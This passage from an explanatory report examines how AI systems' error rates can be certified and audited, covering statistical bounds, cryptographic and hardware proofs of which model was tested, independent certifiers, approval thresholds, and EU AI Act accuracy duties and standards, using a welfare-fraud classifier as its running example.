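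The proof doesn't depend on these simulations, but it assumes that the platform can't create versions outside the published groups or influence how the auditor forms those groups. It also assumes that the detector recognises at least one version of everything harmful. If the highest score in one harmful group is only 0.05, the bound on the harmful share is 400%, which is vacuous because a share can't exceed 100%.

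The labels are another weak point, because a platform can concentrate its recommendations on the one harmful version that the auditor has labelled harmless. High average agreement among labellers therefore doesn't justify a low η. The auditor needs a limit on the labelling error for every version. In one example with α = 0.90, allowing for an 18% chance of error per version raises the bound from 22% to 40%.

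### Proving which model the provider tested

A provider can commit to a model without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the model's file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the company publishes the hash of version 4 before anyone draws the test claims, an inspector can later check that the agency is running the same file. The hash should also cover the flagging cut-off, since a different cut-off makes a different classifier. But the inspector needs the file to calculate its hash, and the hash alone doesn't show how the model performed.

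A zero-knowledge proof solves both problems. The provider runs the model and produces a proof that the model with the published hash gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. South and colleagues built such proofs for several kinds of model. The table gives the times for a single output, which for the language model is one token (a word fragment).

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
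|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |

Proving 1,000 decisions one after another would take about 48 minutes for the random forest. It would take 32 days for the language model, even if each decision were a single token.

The same method can check the system after deployment. An auditor picks past decisions at random and asks the provider to prove that the certified model produced them. If the provider has switched to a cheaper model that decides 5% of claims differently, checking 59 decisions would expose the switch with 95% probability. The provider can produce these proofs later, so they don't delay the decisions.

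*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to much larger language models. The provider commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the provider can't adapt the model to them. For texts of 512 tokens, proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. At the speed of the smaller models, 1,000 claims of that length would take 11 to 16 hours to prove on one graphics processor.

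Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up measurements of the model's separate operations on artificial inputs, rather than timing complete proofs. Their method also uses a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The copy might decide a few claims differently from the model in use, so an authority would need to know how often the two disagree.

Secure hardware is another way to keep the model secret. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs a statement of what it loaded and the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the provider loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test data, so neither sees the other's material. Users can later receive a signed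 confirmation that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's secure hardware. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. For 1,000 claims of 500 tokens each, that comes to about three days and $29. Investigating the same claims would cost £26,440 at the rate for housing benefit reviews, so the price of the proof hardly matters. The loss of accuracy may matter more, because memory limits forced them to compress the model, which lowered its score on a knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Secure graphics processors should ease both the memory and speed problems. The parties still have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of secure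 hardware.

None of these methods shows that the test data were representative or genuine. If the company picks 1,000 easy claims and the classifier gets them all right, the company can still attach a valid proof to the resulting bound of 0.3%. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) adds that an auditor may collude with the platform and supply answers that the model never gave, in which case a proof would show only that the calculation from those false answers was correct.

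The agency can prevent hand-picking of test claims by combining commitments with a public draw. The company publishes the hash of its classifier, and the agency publishes the hash of its claims register. A public lottery number then determines which claims enter the test. This procedure doesn't verify the labels, because cryptography can't show whether a claimant concealed income. Someone has to investigate, and the agency has to trust that person or check the work.

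### Independent certifiers

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes an economic case for independent certification. Buyers who can't tell good systems from bad ones discount every provider's claims, so a careful provider can't charge more for its care. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because nobody has verified it. It can also put an honest company at a disadvantage, since regulators and competitors can use the weaknesses it admits against it, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids this. An independent certificate would let a provider with a 3% error rate prove its advantage over one with 6%.

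Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a similar case for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They propose four levels of assurance, and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The proposed audits would cover much more than error rates, including information security and how a company makes safety decisions. A bound on the error rate is easier to verify independently, because an auditor who draws and labels decided claims hardly needs the provider's statements.

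The first difficulty is that a certifier paid by the provider has a reason to please it, and the provider can look for a lenient one. Even if all certifiers are strict, the provider can try several. If 14 of them each test a borderline classifier once, it again has about an even chance of a false pass, although every certifier has worked correctly. A register of tests therefore has to cover all certifiers. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and alternatives to payment by the audited company. An authority could, for example, collect a fee from each provider and assign the certifier. Letting the agency choose would be less safe, since an agency that has already promised savings from the classifier also wants a low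 error bound.

Certifiers also have to be competent. Verma and colleagues note that AI auditing lacks the established tools and measures of financial auditing. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on system-level audits, and nearly two thirds of them proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Brundage and colleagues call for accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. For risk certificates, such a body could have a second team retest a random sample of the systems that a certifier has tested, including those that failed. If far more than one in twenty of the certifier's bounds turn out to be false, its samples or labels are probably flawed.

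Access is often the hardest condition to meet. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually grant outsiders access to non-public information through individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. For a certificate based on decided claims, the auditor needs the claims register, the record of the classifier's decisions and the authority to have claims investigated. The company can keep its weights and training data secret. Access can still be difficult because the register contains personal information, and the company may hold the record of decisions if the classifier runs on its computers. The agency should therefore secure the auditor's access in the purchase contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

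## Setting a threshold and deciding on approval

Even if an independent auditor vouches for the agency's bound, someone still has to decide whether to approve version 4 for use. The natural rule is to approve a system only if its upper bound B is at most the threshold τ. If τ is 5%, version 4 passes because its bound is 4.05%.

### Approving a bad system or refusing a good one

An authority that follows this rule can still approve a system whose true error rate is above τ, or refuse one whose rate is below it. The confidence level keeps the chance of wrongly approving a system at 5% or less, but it doesn't limit the chance of wrongly refusing one, which depends on the size of the test set and how far the system's true error rate is below τ.

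Suppose the true error rate p is 3%, and the agency wants a classifier this good to pass 80% of the time. The normal approximation gives the number of test claims:

n ≈ ( 1.645 √(τ(1 − τ)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p)) )² / (τ − p)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing. The two terms in the bracket are 0.358 and 0.144, so n is 0.502² / 0.02², or about 630 claims. The exact binomial calculation gives a consistent result. On 630 claims the classifier may make at most 22 errors, and with a true error rate of 3% it stays within that limit about 80% of the time.

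The number of claims needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. A classifier with a true rate of 2% needs about 250 claims, and one with 4% needs about 2,740. At the councils' rate of £26.44 per review, labelling would cost £16,700 for the 3% classifier and £72,400 for the 4% one.

The table compares this rule with a simpler one, which approves any system whose measured error rate is at most 5%.

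| Test claims | Rule | Approves a 3% classifier | Approves a 6% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Bound | 19% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Measured score | 92% | 44% |
| 200 | Bound | 28% | 0.6% |
| 200 | Measured score | 96% | 34% |
| 630 | Bound | 80% | 0.3% |
| 630 | Measured score | over 99% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Bound | 94% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Measured score | over 99% | 10% |

When data are scarce, a rule based on the bound disadvantages the provider. With 100 claims, the authority would refuse four out of five classifiers with a 3% error rate. Using the score instead puts claimants at risk, because almost half of the classifiers with a 6% error rate would be approved. A larger test only partly solves this, since a classifier with an error rate just above 5% would pass on its score about half the time whatever the sample size.

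An authority could go further and approve every system unless the data prove a violation. In a test on 100 claims, it would then refuse only classifiers that made ten or more errors. It would approve 92% of classifiers with a true error rate of 6%, and 45% of classifiers with a true error rate of 10%.

Placing this burden on the provider is reasonable where it can buy more labels. The rule is harder to meet in fields where cases are rare, and refusing a good system also harms the public if the process it would have replaced is worse. In such cases, an authority can lower the confidence level and still require a bound. At 80% confidence, about 270 claims would be enough for the 3% classifier, compared with about 1,060 at 99%.

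The choice of formula affects the number of claims needed even more. With Hoeffding's formula, which Levy and Perl use, the 3% classifier would need about 4,700 claims instead of 630. They acknowledge that using this formula may force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal

Levy and Perl want to separate the value judgement in an approval from the measurement. In Stage One, before any test, a competent authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate. It also sets the range of small input changes, such as camera noise or a rephrased sentence, that must not alter the system's decision. In Stage Two, the developer runs two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system receives a certificate if and only if the resulting upper bound on the failure rate is at most the limit.

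The tools need only the system's answers, not its weights, so a regulator or an outside assessor can repeat the test. After a material update or a change in the system's use, the developer has to test again against the same two numbers. Levy and Perl compare the limit to an engineering acceptance criterion, which cannot be derived from the product's behaviour or left to its manufacturer. Without such a criterion, developers set the limit without saying so when they choose a training objective or a cut-off.

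Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the tool for a single input. They treat a failure as a random event, such as a scratch on a lens, and not as an attack. The tool works as follows for a picture:

1. Make a set of random variants of the picture, typically 1,000, in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount.
2. Run the network on each variant, and record the highest confidence score of any label other than the original one.
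3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a cut-off, such as 60%.

In Levy and Katz's example, the recorded scores have a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The cut-off of 60% lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of variants exceed it and the picture gets a robustness score of 96%.

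The 96% score makes the network look more accurate than it is. A network's confidence scores add up to 100%, so if a wrong label scores above 50%, the network always chooses it. By the same normal curve, the network misclassifies at least 49% of the variants, but RoMA counts only the 4% with a confident wrong answer. Levy and Katz justify the cut-off by expecting a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. The 96% is therefore meaningful only for a system that gives such a warning and has an operator who can act on it.

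In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend RoMA to a whole category, such as cats. Their tool samples pictures from the category, discards those the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in that average. They tested it on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, using 100 pictures per category. The average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

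### Whether the tools measure what the proposal needs

The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3% of unaltered test pictures, but the scores suggest a failure rate below 0.5% because gRoMA discards those pictures. An authority that set a 1% limit on failures and relied on gRoMA would approve this network, even though its error rate on unaltered pictures is more than six times the limit. The authority would have to add that error rate, which a held-out test measures, to the gRoMA figure.

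The margin around the scores is also too narrow. Levy and colleagues allowed an error of five percentage points and calculated that the chance of exceeding it was below 0.16% in every category. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the individual scores can never exceed, which for a probability are 0 and 100%. Levy and colleagues instead used limits of five standard deviations on either side, estimated from the same pictures. With the true limits and 100 pictures, the margin at 95% confidence is 12.2 points, so the score for cats shows only that at most 12.7% of disturbed pictures fail. No valid method could lower that bound below about 3% with 100 pictures, even if every score were perfect.

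The assumption that scores are normally distributed is a larger problem. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 test pictures produced normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, the tool completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90.5% in another. In the second, the average score over the ten categories was about 98.4%. If that average leaves out the pictures without a result, the average for all pictures could be between 89% and 98.5%, and the missing pictures may well be the less stable ones.

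Even when the scores pass the test for normality, the estimate may be wrong about rare failures. For a limit of one in a billion, the cut-off has to lie about six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores typically lies a little over three above it, so the data can't show whether the scores still follow the normal curve further out. Suppose one variant in 10,000 falls into a narrow pocket where the network is confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 would miss the pocket 90% of the time. Levy and Perl warn that this danger could lead to "falsely certifying an unsafe system". For a limit of 1%, the cut-off lies only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A borderline system would then produce about ten failures among 1,000 variants, and one could count them without assuming a normal curve. That assumption is needed only when the limit is too low to check against the sample.

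Levy and Perl's evidence for the tool's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with an exact but slow method on small artificial networks. The exact method finished on six of them.

| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
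| 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

These are good estimates of common failures, and RoMA needed only about eight minutes for each. But an authority with a limit of 10% that relied on the estimate would have approved the network in the top row, whose actual failure rate is above the limit. An error of one percentage point is also ten million times the aviation limit. Levy and Perl mention the ACAS Xu networks, which help aircraft avoid collisions, as an example of networks small enough for an exact calculation. In the comparison, however, the exact method did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu tests, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates of 97% to 99% robustness were.

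The same experiments also tested language models that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the changes were typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimates from 500 sentences were still close to the exact figures, at 94.44% against 94.61% for one model and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other. Levy and Perl find this encouraging but concede that no formal certificate is possible without normality. They suggest narrowing the range of input changes until the scores become normal. The tool's limitations would then determine what the authority certifies, which Stage One was supposed to settle in advance.

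Their main illustration is the emergency brake's camera system. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs:

total risk ≈ sum of (share of time in a condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose the limit on the total failure rate is 1%, glare affects 5% of pictures, scratches affect 1% and noise affects all of them. The authority could then allow failure rates of 4% under glare, 20% with scratches and 0.6% from noise, since 0.2% + 0.2% + 0.6% is 1%. This turns a limit for the whole system into limits that engineers can test one at a time. It requires good estimates of how often each condition occurs, and it does not account for pictures with both glare and scratches, where the failure rate may be much higher than with either alone.

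Levy and Perl then describe how the test would run, but they don't run it. They don't name a network or report a number of pictures or a bound, and their limit of one failure in a billion hours is far beyond what sampling can establish. They call the case study a "structured proof-of-concept" and leave full validation to future work, but their conclusion wrongly describes it as producing "a concrete, auditable certificate".

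The weaknesses of RoMA and gRoMA do not undermine the two-stage idea. The benefits agency could publicly set a limit and then apply the exact bound to 1,000 randomly chosen claims. That test would cover ordinary errors without assuming a normal distribution, and an outsider could repeat it more easily.

### Where the threshold can come from

The 5% threshold does not come from the statistics. It could be based on human performance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best one. They describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other patients see a specialist only if their family doctor finds a suspicious mole. A program that replaces the dermatologists should perform better than they do, but one that supports family doctors could perform less well. A program that only decides whom a specialist sees first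 might be acceptable even if it is less accurate than the existing procedure, whereas one whose decisions patients can't contest should perhaps be more accurate. They conclude that no single threshold can work for all programs.

To use the replaced process as the standard, an organisation has to measure it, and few do. Amsterdam did so for Smart Check, a welfare model that it later shelved. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, while the first version of the model wrongly flagged foreigners and men more often. Neither was better for everyone, so the city couldn't use the comparison to set a threshold without deciding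 whose errors matter more.

A flawed process is also a poor standard for judging its replacement. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. A new system that is "no worse" then inherits the old one's faults. The choice of comparison can also change the verdict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website about the city's research, Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method in its pilot and raised fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports wrote that overall performance had got worse. The two sources may have compared the pilot with different baselines.

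The old process's error rate is also only an estimate. If caseworkers got 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, their true error rate could be as low as 3.9%. So the classifier's bound of 4.05% is below the measured 5% but does not by itself prove that the classifier is better. As with two competing products, it is better to compare the classifier and the caseworkers on the same random sample of claims.

When a procedure is entirely new, the authority has nothing to compare it with and has to start from the harm. Suppose the agency receives 300,000 claims a year, of which 294,000 are honest. A 4% limit on false alarms would allow it to investigate 11,760 honest people every year, and a 1% limit would allow 2,940. These numbers are easier to argue about than percentages, though they don't determine what is tolerable. That also depends on what an investigation involves. A limit that is reasonable when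 the agency only requests one more document would be far too high if it stopped payments during the investigation.

### Aviation and speed limits as precedents

Levy and Perl cite aviation to show that a regulator can commit to a number. The limit of one failure in a billion hours came from decades of expert deliberation, and they report no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under the industry's standard. But in aviation, everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, passengers share both the risk and the benefit of flying, and investigators examine every accident. The people whom the agency wrongly flags get no benefit from the flag, and many of the errors may never be discovered. Levy and Perl concede that many new uses of AI have no accident record and no consensus, and that public deliberation would have to create that consensus.

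Their other precedent is the speed limit. They argue that society accepts some road deaths in exchange for mobility, and that a limit on an AI system's failures would make the same kind of trade-off explicit. The comparison shows that a limit above zero isn't scandalous in itself, but it is less useful as a model for choosing the limit. A speed limit applies to behaviour that drivers can control and police can measure on the spot, while τ applies to the harm itself. Most people at risk on the road also travel on it, whereas most people who set limits for a benefits agency will never claim benefits.

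### What a re-test can refute

The best argument for a numerical limit is accountability. A certificate states a limit on how often a system fails, and Levy and Perl write that a re-test "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". Documents about oversight procedures and responsible officers state no such limit, so no failure rate can contradict them. Levy and Perl also argue that a certificate puts responsibility on the developer before deployment, instead of on users and supervisors who cannot assess the system.

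A re-test often neither confirms nor refutes a certificate. Suppose a provider certifies an error rate of at most 5%, and the agency later checks 1,000 fresh claims from the same population. Finding 38 errors or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, and finding 63 or more would show with the same confidence that it is above 5%. Any number from 39 to 62 would show neither. If the true rate is 6%, the re-test refutes the certificate only about 36% of the time, compared with about 98% of the time if the true rate is 8%.

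A rule therefore has to specify in advance what happens when a result falls in between. The agency could require a larger test, or suspend the system until the provider proves compliance again. The agency also has to decide who is responsible if the population changes. Otherwise, a provider whose system fails can argue that the certificate was correct for last year's claims.

The limit could even weaken accountability for individual errors. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate might become a legal benchmark, but they leave open how this would affect liability. A provider might then tell a wrongly accused claimant that the system stayed within its approved rate, although approval of the system neither makes a wrong decision correct nor settles who is liable for it.

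### Certifying a system that should not exist

A precise number can make a system look legitimate when the real objection is to using the system at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 such applications in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS. They argue that all eight share seven flaws that technical changes can't remove, and conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

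A certificate can reveal such flaws as low accuracy, unequal error rates and, if someone repeats the test, the effects of distribution shift, but not that a correct prediction leads to a harmful decision. Wang and colleagues mention research in which setting higher bail for people predicted to reoffend made them more likely to reoffend. They also imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. Even if a certificate was correct when the scheme began, it would not cover most of the scheme's problems.

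The agency's classifier doesn't quite fit the definition, because it estimates whether a claim is fraudulent now rather than what a person will do later. The objection still applies to such systems. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how civil rights activists took the Dutch government to court over SyRI, a secret system that combined personal data from many databases to find possible welfare fraud. They objected to its secrecy and its intrusion into private life, and a tight bound on its error rate would not have addressed either complaint.

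Defenders of certificates can reply that critics also need measurements. Wang and colleagues recount that Epic, a US health software company, advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an independent study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling that version. A required test before deployment might have revealed the gap years earlier. The approval rule also meets part of Wang and colleagues' demand by requiring the developer to prove that the system is accurate enough.

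The alternatives to the classifier also matter, as Wang and colleagues accept. In the agency's test, the classifier flagged 30 claims, of which 10 were fraudulent. To find 10 frauds by random checks, investigators would have to examine about 500 claims, 490 of them honest. If the agency is going to look for fraud anyway, it would investigate far fewer honest claimants by using the classifier. However, a classifier may place the burden on the same people repeatedly, whereas random checks spread it evenly.

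*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions to help decide whether to build a system at all, including whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. An authority should require answers to such questions before it discusses the threshold τ, and should be free to refuse a system even if its error bound is excellent.

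### Who has a say in the limit

Levy and Perl require a public limit, set in a way that can be defended to the people affected, but they do not specify the process. Amsterdam's experience shows how much this leaves undecided. The city presented its Smart Check model to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and other variables from the model and went ahead with the pilot. It then shelved the model because it could not be certain of preventing discrimination.

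The project's manager told reporters that the council would never have supported the idea because its members feared another scandal. Even if that is true, it is no reason to discount their advice, because the errors would have affected them. Officials are also likely to misjudge what claimants would accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits systematically overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when they were paid for realistic answers. A hypothetical right of appeal increased that trust only slightly.

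A public limit is still better than a private one. Wang and colleagues warn that agencies which buy such systems often hand over policy decisions to the developer without noticing. An agency that fixes τ before the purchase keeps at least one of these decisions. However, the consultation is meaningful only if the people affected can answer "not at all" as well as "5%", and the authority should have to give reasons if it overrules them.

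### Human oversight after a pass

Levy and Perl are sceptical of human supervision because people who watch over fast automated systems tend to trust them too much. They see stronger supervision as an interim measure for systems that their method can't yet certify. But a certificate may make this overtrust worse. An investigator who knows that version 4 errs on at most 4.1% of claims might assume that a flag is almost certainly right, yet 20 of the 30 flags in the agency's test were wrong. The agency should therefore give investigators the share of flags that are correct instead of the overall bound, and test the decisions that staff make with the classifier's help as well as the classifier alone.

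A pass doesn't remove the need for appeals either. Wang and colleagues argue that people can contest a decision only if they have an explanation, access to the data about them and someone who can correct mistakes. They found no satisfactory appeals process in any of their eight cases, and think providing one would use up much of the promised saving. The certificate at least lets the agency estimate this cost before it buys the system. The false alarm rate on honest claims is 2%, with an upper bound of 3%, so the agency should expect to flag about 5,900 honest people a year and prepare for up to 8,800.

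## Where law and standards could use certificates

The benefits agency can set a limit of 5% and insist on a bound, but European law doesn't require it to do either. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare it, and a test score without a bound could satisfy both duties. US law goes further in at least one narrow field, where makers of rapid influenza tests have to show that the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the measured score, reaches a fixed minimum.

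### The accuracy duty in the AI Act

Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as policing or public services, or is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as an MRI scanner. The agency's classifier probably falls under Annex III, which covers systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

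Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the European Commission defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task, so the term does not mean the share of correct decisions here. The provider chooses the metrics, but under Annex IV it must justify them in its technical documentation and give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups on whom the system will be used.

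Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, refers to the "expected level" of these metrics. An expected level is an estimate rather than a limit, so a provider could probably declare "97% accurate" whether the test had 100 cases or 100,000.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closest to describing a certificate. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", a phrase the Act doesn't define. On a strict reading, a provider would have to set a limit before the test, such as 5%, and then show with a stated confidence that the error rate is below it. On a lenient reading, a measured error rate of 3% would be enough. The difference matters a great deal when tests are small.

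Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document how they chose the test data and estimated the uncertainty. They leave open how much of the plausible range should lie on the right side of the threshold. They note that the most common way to estimate that range is bootstrapping, which means resampling the test data. Like ordinary error bars, bootstrapping fails for very accurate systems. If a classifier decides 59 claims without an error, every new sample drawn from those claims is also free of errors, so the estimated range runs from 0% to 0%.

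The duty to report accuracy for groups has the same gap. In the earlier example, the classifier got 6 of 100 minority claims wrong. Reporting it as "94% accurate for this group" would meet the wording of Annex IV, although the data only support the claim that the error rate is at most 11.5%.

Calculating such figures requires knowing who belongs to the group. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outsider who wants to recheck a group's bound a year later may therefore find that the data has been deleted. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping the number of cases and errors for each group, which is enough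 to recalculate the exact bound but not to verify the labels or the group membership.

### Who would check the declared accuracy

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so usually nobody outside the company checks the figure before the system goes into use. The main exception is biometrics, where a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) may have to be involved. Many high-risk products, such as medical devices, also go through an outside assessment under their sector's law.

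For the fraud classifier, the software company would write the documentation, declare the accuracy and approve its own system. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million, or more for large companies. The agency, as the deployer, must follow the instructions for use and monitor the system.

The file could help an inspector detect repeated attempts, because Annex IV requires it to contain test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed. Taken literally, that includes reports of tests the system failed. An inspector who found 14 reports could correct the bound for 14 attempts. This works only if the provider keeps the failed tests' reports in the file, and there is no public register to check it against. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. If the form has no field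 for the number of test cases, nobody will be able to calculate a bound from it.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. This comes close to the idea of letting an authority assign the certifier, although the provider still pays the notified body directly.

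After a sale, the provider has to follow a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to set out a template for this plan in a binding legal act. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The template would be a good place to recommend fresh random samples with known true outcomes. Without them, a provider could meet its monitoring duty by counting complaints, which rarely reveal frauds that the classifier missed.

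### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The table gives the dates that now matter for a certificate.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request for AI standards expires |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems, such as those for benefits, hiring and policing |
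| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last date could matter most to the benefits agency. If version 4 is in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the agency have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, any limit on version 4's error rate has to come from the purchase contract, national law or the agency's own rules.

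### The missing accuracy standard

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce ten sets of standards or related documents, including one on accuracy, by 31 August 2025. Where applicable, the documents should contain testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria".

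No accuracy standard existed by then, and the plan has since changed. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had finished a version of prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and was about to send it to the Commission. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment, would follow. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 under the title "Transparency" and had no part on accuracy.

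A separate project on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN. DIN gives the same starting date for prEN 18229-5, on robustness.

The old number still causes confusion. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a document about transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2. A provider who orders that draft to learn how to measure accuracy will probably get the wrong document.

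Nothing public yet shows how the new standard will treat sampling error. The scope statement in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists only "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems".

The timetable is tight. The quality management standard, EN 18286, took about nine months to go from public enquiry to publication. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry would start within weeks, as part of an exceptional effort to speed up the work. The draft failed to get enough votes and drew 1,288 comments, but the Luxembourg data sheet lists the standard as published by July 2026. At the same speed, the accuracy standard would have to enter its enquiry by about March 2027 to appear before the duties begin. This is possible because the drafters can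 reuse the text from February 2026, but the Commission's request expires first unless the Commission extends it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the standard will settle how much accuracy is enough, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates. They expect it to regulate procedure. That is a good reason not to expect a threshold, but a requirement to report a bound would also be procedural. Providers would have to state the number of cases, how they drew them, the number of errors of each type and an upper bound at 95% confidence. The provider and the authorities would still decide what error rate is acceptable, as they do under the Act now.

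Other drafts could supply the rest of a certificate. According to ETUC, prEN 18284 defines ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, and prEN 18228, on risk management, includes methods for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* lists the public enquiry on prEN 18228 as open until the end of July 2026. A provider would take the sampling rules from one standard, the formula from another and the threshold from a third. The committees would have to ensure that all three refer to the same population and the same kind of error.

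### What the international standard says about uncertainty

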